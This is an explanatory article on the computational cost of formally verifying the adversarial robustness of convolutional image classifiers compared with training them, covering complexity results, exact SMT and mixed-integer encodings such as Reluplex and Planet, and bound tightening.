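# The computational cost of verifying convolutional neural networks compared with training them

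## What is verified in a convolutional network, and how the cost is counted

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes. Such a network can be very accurate on ordinary photographs, yet a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change its answer from the right class to a wrong one. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. Verifying a network means proving mathematically that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of a given photograph.

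Such a proof can take a great deal of computation, and it is natural to compare this with the computation used to train the network. The comparison needs some care because a training run covers many thousands of images and has a length known in advance, whereas a proof covers a single image and its length can't be known beforehand.

### How a convolutional network computes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer slides a set of small filters over this grid. Each filter is a block of weights, say 5 pixels by 5 pixels and three colours deep. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 numbers underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds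 to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image.

*Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), works out the size of one such layer. Ten 5-by-5 filters slide over a 32-by-32 colour image, with a border of zeros around it so that the output keeps the same width and height. The layer has only 760 parameters (ten filters with 75 weights and one bias each), but it needs 768,000 multiplications and additions to produce its 10,240 output numbers. A layer without weight sharing, in which every output had its own weight for every input, would need more than 31 million weights for the same input and output sizes.

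Each output then passes through a ReLU, the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks also contain pooling layers, which shrink the grid, usually by keeping only the largest number in each 2-by-2 block. After several rounds of filtering, ReLU and pooling, one or more ordinary layers turn the result into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

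Weight sharing reduces the number of parameters but not the number of ReLUs. The layer in the lecture has 760 parameters and 10,240 ReLUs. Each ReLU takes its input from a different patch of the image, so one can pass its input through while its neighbour outputs zero. The filters are linear and would be easy to reason about on their own, so the difficulty of verification comes from the ReLUs and, in networks that use it, max pooling.

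### The robustness property

Most verifiers try to prove local robustness, which is defined around a single photograph x₀ whose correct class is y. The input set contains every image obtained by changing each pixel value of x₀ by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it classifies every image in this set as y.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, restate this as an optimisation problem. Write s(x, c) for the score of class c on image x. The margin over a rival class j is the difference between two scores:

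m(x) = s(x, y) − s(x, j)

As long as this margin is positive, class j does not win. The verifier therefore has to find the smallest margin over all images within ε of x₀ and all rival classes j, and show that it is above zero. With ten classes, there are nine margins to check.

There are too many possible images to check one by one. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A common radius for it is 2/255, so each colour value may move by up to two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Even if only whole steps count, each of the 3,072 values has up to five settings, which makes about 10 to the power of 2,147 images around one photograph. The property to be verified also covers all the fractional values in between.

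The verifier can prove robustness without finding the exact minimum margin. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a positive lower bound on the margin is enough. A single image with a negative margin disproves robustness. The hard cases are those where the true minimum is close to zero, because a rough bound will not settle them. Settling them exactly is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

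A problem with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to solve by hand. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], which is a radius of 1 around the two-pixel "image" (0, 0), and let the margin be

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The task is to prove that m is positive on the whole square. The two ReLUs together always equal the largest of four numbers: 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. None of these can exceed 2 on the square, so m is at least 0.5, and it reaches this true minimum all along the edge where x₁ = 1. Listing the cases works here because two ReLUs leave only four. A verifier for a real network needs a method that does not depend on listing them all, and this small problem makes it easy to see how tight a bound each method gives.

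### Testing, attacks and proof

The usual way to check a network is to run it on examples and count the mistakes. An attack also runs the network on examples, but it searches for ones that cause mistakes. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts from an image inside the allowed set, computes which small change to the pixels would increase the network's error most, and takes a step in that direction. If the new image is outside the set, the attack moves it back inside, and then it repeats the process.

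Both can only find failures. Suppose the attack on the small problem starts at (0.5, 0). The margin there is 1.5 and falls as x₁ grows, so the search moves to the edge x₁ = 1, where the margin is 0.5, the true minimum. But the search can't rule out a lower value elsewhere. If it starts at (−0.5, 0) instead, both ReLUs output zero, the margin is 2.5 and the surface is flat in every direction, so the search has no slope to follow and stays there, two units above the minimum.

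Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that finding n inputs that break a network shows only that at least n such inputs exist, whereas a security guarantee must show that there are at most n. They also point out that a network that withstands an attack that needs little computation may fail against one that needs more, so a good result against one attack can mean only that the attack was weak.

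A verifier can return three answers: the property holds, here is a counterexample, or unknown. Two terms describe how far to trust it. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is cheap, since a program that answers "unknown" to everything is perfectly sound. Many useful verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute a quick lower bound on the margin and give up if the bound is negative, even though the network may well be robust. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require soundness of every formal method and treat completeness as something that tools often have to give up. (Usage varies a little. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it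 confirms every true property, and on that definition an attack that answers "robust" whenever it finds nothing would count as complete, though certainly not as sound.)

A complete verifier is only guaranteed to reach an answer given enough time, and in practice researchers set a limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, define a verification instance as a network, a property and a timeout. The property is typically one image with one radius. The rules of this annual contest cap the total timeout for a set of instances at six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150, a heavy penalty that makes sense because an unsound verifier is worse than none.

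A timeout leaves the property undecided and shows only that deciding it would take longer than the limit. An average running time that includes timeouts therefore underestimates the average time needed to decide every instance.

### What one proof covers

A successful proof applies to one image at one radius, and does not cover other test images or the same image at a larger radius. Goodfellow and Papernot regard this as a basic limitation, since nobody can list in advance all the images near which a classifier ought to be stable. They add that the choice of neighbourhood around each image is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers keep neighbourhoods small so that people will agree that everything inside shows the same object, but the region where the classifier's answer ought to stay constant is presumably larger and less regular.

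To assess the network as a whole, researchers repeat the proof over many test images and report the verified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust at the stated radius. The result applies only to those images. Repeating the proof also multiplies the computation, because most verifiers handle each image's neighbourhood separately. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that they do so even where the images are similar and some of the work could be shared.

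The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the deployed network rounds its numbers, and its output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds them. Szász and colleagues used this difference to build networks that pass verification but misbehave in a particular computing environment.

### Counting the cost

We compare the computation needed for verification and training in multiples of a forward pass, written F, which is one evaluation of the network on one input. A forward pass takes more computation in a larger network, so counting in F removes the most obvious effect of size.

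Training converts into this unit easily. For each example the network computes its scores (the forward pass), and then the training program works backwards through the layers to find out how each weight should change (the backward pass). At each layer the backward pass computes two things: how the error depends on that layer's weights, and how it depends on that layer's input, which the layer before needs in its turn. Each costs about as much as the layer's forward computation, so the backward pass costs about 2F and the whole round trip about 3F. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* accordingly gives the formula

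training cost ≈ 3 × F × (number of examples) × (number of epochs)

where an epoch is one pass through the training set. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a run of 100 epochs costs about 15 million F.

The factor of 3 is an approximation. Epoch AI found that the backward pass can take between one and three times as much computation as the forward pass, depending on the network. The first layer needs only half of the backward computation because it has no earlier layer to pass gradients to. Updating the weights adds noticeable computation in some networks with small batches, but a negligible amount in convolutional networks, where each weight is used in many operations. In deep convolutional networks, the backward pass takes close to twice as much computation as the forward pass. This approximation is accurate enough here because the computation needed for verification can vary by orders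 of magnitude.

The computation for an attack can be counted the same way. Each step calculates how the error depends on the pixels but not on the weights, so it can skip half of the backward pass. One step takes about 2F, and an attack of 50 steps about 100F.

The computation used in verification is harder to express in F. Some verifiers push bounds through the layers with much the same operations as a forward pass, so counting their work in F is meaningful. Others use a general-purpose solver, whose steps have no counterpart in a forward pass. For these, researchers usually have only a running time, which they must convert to an amount of arithmetic by multiplying it by the hardware's peak speed and the fraction of that peak in use. That fraction is uncertain. Epoch AI measured values between 0.3 and 0.75 on graphics processors (GPUs) for most of the networks it tried, so two jobs of equal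 length on the same chip may differ in arithmetic by a factor of 2.5.

Time and arithmetic can also rank two methods in opposite orders. A GPU can perform thousands of operations at once if they don't depend on one another, so a method that does ten times the arithmetic will finish first if the hardware runs its operations more than ten times as fast. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) shows such reversals for several kinds of network. For example, setting most of a network's weights to zero can cut the number of operations by orders of magnitude without a matching gain in speed, because fetching numbers from memory takes longer than multiplying them. *The Framework Tax* (2023) also notes that operation counts often fail to predict running times.

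This affects verifiers because some run mainly on ordinary processors and others on GPUs. The organisers of the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues, let each team choose one of three machines with about the same rental price: one with 64 processor cores and no GPU, and two with fewer cores and a GPU. That is fair for a contest, but different tools can do quite different amounts of arithmetic in an hour. A running time can therefore be compared with training only if the hardware is stated, and a figure in F calculated from a running time is accurate to within a factor of a few at best.

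## Why verification is as hard an optimisation problem as training

Training and verification both look for the lowest value of some quantity that the same network computes. Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. Let w stand for all the network's weights and biases, and let the loss be a number that grows as the network's scores favour the wrong classes. The task is then:

minimise, over w, the average loss on the training images

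Verification keeps the weights fixed and changes the image:

minimise, over all x within ε of x₀, the margin s(x, y) − s(x, j)

Both tasks can use gradients from the same backward pass: training uses those for the weights, and an attack uses those for the pixels.

Both problems are also non-convex. A function is convex if its value halfway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a downhill search can't get trapped in a worse one. The margin in the small problem from the previous section is not convex. It is 2.5 at (−1, 0) and 0.5 at (1, 0), which average 1.5, but it is 2.5 halfway between them. Training can be non-convex even with two weights, as in a network that outputs w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) and has one training example with input 1 and target 1. The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both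 give zero error, but the weights halfway between them, (1.25, 1.25), give an output of about 1.56 and a squared error of about 0.32.

### Why training can stop early and a proof cannot

Training can stop at any weights that give a low loss, because a network that classifies new images well is useful even if other weights would give a lower loss. Large networks also tend to have many good solutions. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* that a network with more hidden neurons than training examples can always fit the examples exactly, unless two of them contradict each other. They add that gradient descent trains networks with millions of neurons, although in general it guarantees neither its running time nor the quality of its result.

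Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, points out that a "safe" answer has to establish an inequality for every input in the set. Proving robustness therefore requires a bound on the global minimum of the margin. Looking for a counterexample is much like training, since any image with a negative margin will do.

If the constant in the small problem were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the true minimum would be −0.5 and the property would be false. The gradient search that got stuck at (−0.5, 0) would still stop there, with a margin of 1.5. When training gets stuck, the loss stays high and the developer knows to start again, but a stuck attack ends with a positive margin, just as an attack on a robust network would.

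The training equivalent of a robustness proof is a proof that no weights bring the loss below a given value, which ordinary training doesn't attempt. Complexity theory compares the exact versions of the two problems, so its results may not apply directly to what people do in practice.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

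*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early solver for ReLU networks, argued that verification is NP-complete. Verification here means deciding whether some input and its output satisfy a set of linear constraints. In a robustness problem, the output constraint describes a misclassification, so any input that satisfies the constraints is a counterexample.

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete puzzle. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses that each list three variables or their negations. The task is to choose values so that every clause contains at least one true item. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example with three clauses:

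(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

The proof turns any such formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Small pieces of network called gadgets do the work of the logical words. The gadget for "not" computes 1 − x, which swaps 0 and 1. The gadget for "or" takes the three items in a clause and computes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

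If all three items are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If one or more are 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. The "and" gadget adds the clause outputs, and the output constraint requires this sum to equal the number of clauses.

In the example, setting X₁ and X₂ to 1 and the other variables to 0 makes all three clauses output 1, so the sum is 3 and the formula is satisfied. With only X₁ set to 1, the third clause outputs 0 and the sum is 2.

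This works if every input is 0 or 1, but a network accepts any number in between. If every input is ½, each clause adds up to 1.5 and outputs 1, so the network would accept every formula, including those with no solution. The construction therefore needs another gadget to force each input to 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues proposed one that was meant to allow only values very close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it lets every value between 0 and 1 through. They replaced it with

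ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

The gadget computes |x − ½| − ½, which equals zero only when x is 0 or 1. If the output constraint requires this value to be zero for each input variable, the network has a valid input exactly when the 3-SAT formula has a solution. A fast and complete verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that verification is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed the counterexample itself as the certificate, since one forward pass checks it, but they gave no reason why there should be a counterexample that can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which lists the ReLUs that are on (passing their input through) and those that are off (outputting zero). Once the pattern is fixed, the whole network is linear, and the remaining question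 is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. So a short counterexample exists whenever any counterexample does.

A robust network has no counterexample that could serve as a certificate, so proving robustness is co-NP-complete, the complement of an NP-complete problem. Wurm (2026) notes the same for several related properties in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. No known type of short, quickly checkable proof covers every robust network, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

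Simplifying the network doesn't remove the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the hardness result to extremely narrow networks, which have few neurons per layer.

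### Exact training is harder still

The corresponding result for training is older and comes from Blum and Rivest (1988), *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*. Their network has only three nodes, each of which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network's output agree with every training example.

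Exact training is probably harder than any problem in NP when the network has continuous outputs. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that deciding whether any weights bring the total error below a threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The problems no harder than this one form the class ∃ℝ, short for the existential theory of the reals. This class contains all of NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) traces an early version of the result to Zhang in 1992, for networks in which some of the weights are given in advance.

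Abrahamsen and colleagues chose a network layout that was especially hard to train, but Bertschinger and colleagues proved the same result for ordinary fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. They also showed that some integer training sets can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. With a single output, the problem is in NP.

Wurm attributes the difference between the two problems to which quantities are unknown. In verification, the weights are constants, so each layer multiplies unknown values by known numbers. In training, a layer's unknown weights multiply the previous layer's outputs, which also depend on unknown weights. Even the two-weight example above contains the product w₁w₂.

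If a network has no ReLUs and every neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged, verification reduces to a linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. Yet Abrahamsen and colleagues use networks of this kind to prove that training is hard. Wurm also shows that verification becomes ∃ℝ-complete, even without ReLUs, if the weights may vary within small intervals and the verifier must account for every combination.

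Solving the training problem exactly is at least as hard as exact verification, and probably harder. Training is manageable in practice because nobody asks for an exact solution. Abrahamsen and colleagues note that practitioners may be content with an error slightly above the minimum, and that it is unknown whether this easier problem is also hard. They regard their theorem as an indication of practical difficulty rather than "an ultimate truth".

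A verifier can also use an approximate answer if the margin is large, because any positive lower bound is enough, but approximation is still hard in general. Soltanalian turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network whose largest output, with every input between 0 and 1, is m/3 if the formula has a solution. For a suitable family of formulas, the largest output is at most nine tenths of m/3 if the formula has no solution, and telling the two cases apart is still NP-hard. Froese, Grillo and colleagues prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard when the inputs are unrestricted.

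### What this means for trained networks

These theorems are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, they rule out a complete verifier that is fast on every network and every property. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to verify. The networks in the proofs are built by hand to encode logic puzzles, and there is no obvious reason why training on photographs should produce anything similar. Katz and colleagues compare the problem to 3-SAT, which solvers often handle reasonably well in practice despite its worst-case hardness.

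The hard cases probably do not depend on weights being exactly 1 or ½, so the slight irregularity of real weights would not be enough to make them easy. Soltanalian analysed the effect of adding random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The noise changes the correct answer with a probability of at most e^(−m/8), which is tiny for a large formula. So no complete verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. The starting networks are still worst-case ones, though, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

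A small perturbation radius doesn't avoid the worst case, because the first layer can multiply tiny pixel changes by a large constant. A small radius helps in practice only when the trained weights don't amplify the changes too much.

Verification is provably tractable in some restricted cases. Ferlez and Shoukry prove in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that verification time for a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed. Each ReLU switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space, which is a straight line when there are two inputs. Ten ReLUs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 conceivable activation patterns, but ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, and the pattern is constant within each region. Their algorithm lists the regions and solves a linear program for each output constraint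 in each region.

A similar result holds for two-level lattice networks, which compute the largest of several minimums of linear functions. But rewriting a deep network in lattice form can require exponentially more neurons, so a network can be easy to verify relative to its size simply because it is so large.

Both guarantees also depend on a small number of inputs. With n neurons and d inputs, one hidden layer can create on the order of n^d regions, so the running time grows exponentially with d. Froese and colleagues extend the count to networks with ℓ layers of weights and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, where the number of regions can grow as n^((ℓ − 1)d). They also prove that listing the regions is essentially the best general method, assuming that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The guarantees are therefore useful for a controller that takes a few sensor readings, but not for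 an image classifier, since even a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 inputs.

### Parameters and ReLUs in a convolutional layer

Take the convolutional layer from the previous section, but with 32 filters of 3 by 3 pixels instead of ten of 5 by 5. Each filter now has 27 weights and one bias, so the layer has

32 × (27 + 1) = 896 parameters

It has one ReLU for each filter at each position:

32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 ReLUs

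That is about 37 ReLUs per parameter. A fully connected layer has more parameters than ReLUs, since a single ReLU that takes the whole image as input needs 3,073 parameters.

Weight sharing reduces the number of unknowns in training, so this layer adds only 896. It does not do the same for verification, where the weights are known and the unknowns are the pixel values and the states of the ReLUs. Max pooling adds further cases. If this layer feeds into pooling over 2-by-2 blocks, there are 8,192 blocks, and any of the four values in a block might be the largest.

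Training also involves many ReLU evaluations, about 1.6 billion for this layer in one epoch on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. But at each step the weights and the image are fixed, so the program can compute whether each ReLU is on or off without considering other combinations of on and off states.

Most verifiers also gain little from the compactness of convolutions. According to Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, existing tools typically convert a convolutional network into an equivalent fully connected one first. Their method temporarily cuts some neurons off from the layers before them and lets each take any value within bounds computed in advance. It can then drop earlier neurons that no longer affect the output. This works well in convolutional networks because each neuron connects to only a small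 part of the previous layer. If the smaller network is safe, so is the original. If it is not, the counterexample may be an artefact of the simplification, in which case the method restores some connections and tries again.

The worst-case theorems still apply to convolutional networks, because these can end in fully connected layers that can contain the 3-SAT gadgets. Ferlez and Shoukry's guarantee is of no practical use at this size. This one layer has 32,768 boundaries in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and even a tighter bound than n^d allows up to about 2^14,700 regions.

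### How many activation patterns a verifier may face

A simple way to verify any ReLU network is to go through its activation patterns one by one and find the lowest margin for each with a linear program. The four cases used to solve the small problem are its four activation patterns. The lowest margin is 2.5 with both ReLUs off and 0.5 in each of the other three patterns.

A ReLU is unstable if its input can be negative or positive within the input set. Only unstable ReLUs add patterns, because the others have the same state for every allowed image. With k unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2^k patterns. Sälzer and Lange point out that this method runs in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is capped in advance. Even a cap of 20, however, allows about a million patterns.

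A verifier usually has to check far fewer cases than 2 to the power of the number of ReLUs, mostly because many ReLUs are stable. Suppose the 27 weights of a filter in the example layer have an average absolute value of 0.1. If each pixel value moves by at most 2/255, the input to a ReLU moves by at most 27 × 0.1 × 2/255, or about 0.021. The ReLU can be unstable only if its input on the original photograph lies within 0.021 of zero. Quadrupling the radius makes this band four times as wide. The possible ranges also tend to widen with depth, because the inputs to a ReLU in later layers are themselves uncertain.

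Even a small share of unstable ReLUs can produce too many activation patterns to check one by one. If 99 per cent of the 32,768 ReLUs were stable, the remaining 328 or so would allow up to 2³²⁸ patterns, or roughly 10⁹⁹.

But many of these patterns never occur. The ReLUs all depend on the same image, and overlapping filters share pixels, so turning one ReLU on can force another on or off. The ten lines are a simple example, allowing only 56 of 1,024 patterns.

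A verifier also doesn't need to examine every pattern that does occur, because one calculation can settle many of them at once. If the constant in the small problem were 4.5, the margin would be at least 0.5 for every pattern, because neither ReLU can output more than 2. Katz and colleagues saw a comparable effect in networks built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so about 10 to the power of 90 conceivable patterns, yet their solver proved several properties. It could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, and it considered the two states of a ReLU separately only when it had to.

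## Exact encodings for SMT and mixed-integer solvers

A verifier encodes a trained network as a list of constraints for a general-purpose solver. Every number that the network computes becomes a variable. The weights are constants, so each convolutional or fully connected layer becomes a set of linear equations. The input set limits each pixel to a range, and one more inequality requires a negative margin. If no values satisfy all of these constraints, there is no counterexample and the property holds. Exact solvers differ mainly in how they handle ReLUs and max pooling, which are not linear.

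### Reluplex

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built for the aircraft networks, is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. SMT solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for another kind of constraint, here linear inequalities. An ordinary SMT solver can represent each ReLU as a choice between on and off, but it may then have to try every combination, and Katz and colleagues found that this happens in practice.

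Reluplex delays these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that keeps all the equations true while moving variables back into their allowed ranges one at a time. Reluplex stores each ReLU's input and output as separate variables and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function. It first repairs variables that are out of range, then ReLUs whose variables violate the function. If it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU on and one with it off.

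Suppose Reluplex has to check whether a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for an input x between 0 and 1, can output at least 0.5. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 to keep the sum correct. That ReLU's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 too. The equations then force x to 0.5 and the second ReLU's input to −0.5, which matches its output of 0. Every constraint now holds, so Reluplex has found a solution without splitting on either ReLU.

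Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with other solvers on eight simple queries about the aircraft networks, with a four-hour limit on each query. Two of the four ordinary SMT solvers solved none, and the other two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three almost at once and timed out on the five that required case splits. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Proving a harder property for 41 of the networks took Reluplex 1.5 million splits and an average of 2.7 hours per network, although each network has only five inputs and 300 ReLUs.

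Reluplex can take millions of simplex steps on a large network. Computing with exact fractions would make each step at least ten times slower, so Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic. It checks the accumulated error periodically, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

### Planet

Reluplex had no direct support for max pooling. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced a tool called Planet that supports it and tested the tool on a small convolutional network. In Planet, a SAT solver (a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) chooses which ReLUs are on and which number is the largest in each pooling block. Before each new choice, Planet solves a linear program to check whether the choices so far are possible together. If they are not, it finds a small group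 of choices that conflict and adds a rule that stops the search from trying that combination again.

While some ReLUs are still undecided, the linear program has to allow for both states. Write z for a ReLU's input, y for its output, and l and u for a lower and an upper bound on z, with l negative and u positive. Planet replaces the ReLU by three inequalities:

y ≥ 0  
y ≥ z  
y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

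On a graph of y against z, these enclose a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's bent line between l and u. Since the triangle includes every point on that line, the network has no counterexample if the linear program has no solution.

Ehlers tested Planet on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. His network had 507 convolutional outputs, 48 pooling blocks of 16 numbers each, and 18 ReLUs. Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing the inner pixels of one image of a 3 by up to 8 per cent could not make the network classify it as a 4. At 12 per cent, it had not finished after four hours. Ehlers had simplified the network from LeNet, a larger design for which a single linear program took more than 30 minutes to solve. Planet solves at least two linear programs per neuron before its search starts.

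On 500 queries about a different network, which predicts vehicle collisions, Gurobi alone was too slow to be practical. But when Ehlers added the triangle inequalities to its input, Gurobi was a little faster than Planet in most cases, so a general solver could evidently do well if it started with good bounds.

### The mixed-integer encoding

Gurobi can solve mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), in which some variables must be whole numbers. One extra variable a per unstable ReLU is enough to describe the network exactly:

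y ≥ 0  
y ≥ z  
y ≤ u × a  
y ≤ z − l × (1 − a)  
a = 0 or 1

If a is 0, the ReLU is off. The third line gives y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and the second line then requires z ≤ 0. If a is 1, the ReLU is on. The fourth line gives y ≤ z, so y equals z, and the first line then requires z ≥ 0.

A stable ReLU needs no extra variable, because y = z if l is at least zero and y = 0 if u is at most zero. Max pooling needs one 0-or-1 variable for each number in the block and a constraint that exactly one of these variables equals 1. The encoding can leave out any number that can never be the largest.

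The solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation is a linear program that allows exactly the same triangle as Planet's inequalities. If the lowest margin in the relaxation is positive, the property holds. If not, the solver tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately for one of the ReLUs, and keeps splitting cases this way until every case has a positive bound or one of them produces a counterexample.

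In the small problem from the first section, the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and each ReLU's input ranges from l = −2 to u = 2. The MILP therefore has two binary variables, a₁ and a₂. In the relaxation, each output can be as high as z/2 + 1. Their sum can reach x₁ + 2, which is 3 when x₁ = 1, so the relaxation gives a minimum margin of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds but the relaxation can't prove it. At the point (1, 0), for example, the relaxation allows both ReLUs to output 1.5, with a₁ and a₂ at 0.75, whereas the real ReLUs output 1.

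The solver therefore has to branch. With a₁ = 0, the bound rises to 0.5 and that case is finished. With a₁ = 1, the bound stays at −0.5, so the solver also splits on a₂, and both cases then have a bound of 0.5. This takes five linear programs, one more than checking all four activation patterns, although branching is more efficient on larger problems.

### Why tight bounds matter

If the verifier had established only that each ReLU's input lies between −4 and 4, the encoding would still be exact, but its relaxation would give −2.5 instead of −0.5. Switching the first ReLU off would no longer settle that case, and the solver would have to solve seven linear programs. Loose bounds can also make a stable ReLU look unstable, which adds an unnecessary variable, and they loosen the bounds in every later layer.

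Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured the size of this effect in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per image on a small convolutional network for MNIST. When they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|, the average rose to about 4,600 seconds.

A presolve step finds the bounds l and u on each ReLU's input before the main search. It starts with interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest and largest possible contributions to each neuron from the previous layer. This is fast, but the bounds get looser with depth. If they don't determine the sign of a ReLU's input, the presolve step tightens them with linear programs. It stops once the sign is known, because tighter bounds on a stable ReLU would not improve the encoding. Finding the bounds took 3.44 of the 3.5 seconds, and the main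 search took 0.08. Later verifiers get l and u from bound propagation, which takes much less computation than solving linear programs.

### Unrolling a convolution

These encodings make no use of the fact that a convolution applies the same filter everywhere. Ehlers treats a convolutional layer as a set of ordinary linear nodes that happen to share weights. The solver receives a separate equation for each filter at each position:

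z = bias + (27 weights) × (the 27 inputs under the filter)

The layer with 32 three-by-three filters from the previous section has 896 parameters, but it becomes 32,768 equations with about 885,000 coefficients in total. Each equation is sparse, involving only 27 of the 3,072 inputs. At 12 bytes for a coefficient and its position, storing the non-zero coefficients takes about 11 megabytes, whereas a full table with an entry for every input would take about 800 megabytes. A second layer of the same kind would take its input from 32 channels instead of three, so each equation would have 288 coefficients and the layer would need about 113 megabytes.

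Running time probably becomes a problem before memory does. In Ehlers's experiments, Planet never used more than a gigabyte of memory, even when it ran for hours. Unrolling makes each linear program larger, and a network with more ReLUs also requires more linear programs, because presolve may need two for every ReLU and the search needs one for every case.

A GPU does little to speed up the simplex method, because each of its many small steps depends on the result of the one before, and sparse equations scatter the data across memory. Solvers can process separate images and search branches in parallel, but each follows its own sequence of steps, which suits CPU cores better.

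Teams' choices of hardware in the annual verification competition are consistent with this. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools, ten of which ran on a machine with a GPU. The three that ran on the 64-core machine without a GPU finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth. This is weak evidence about the hardware, since the tools also differ in their methods and in how much work has gone into them.

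### Networks with over 100,000 ReLUs

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified was a residual network, a convolutional network with extra connections that skip some layers. It classifies CIFAR-10 images and has 107,496 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than any complete verifier had handled. At a radius of 8/255, the verifier took an average of 15 seconds per image on eight processor cores, and only 0.31 per cent of images reached the 20-minute time limit.

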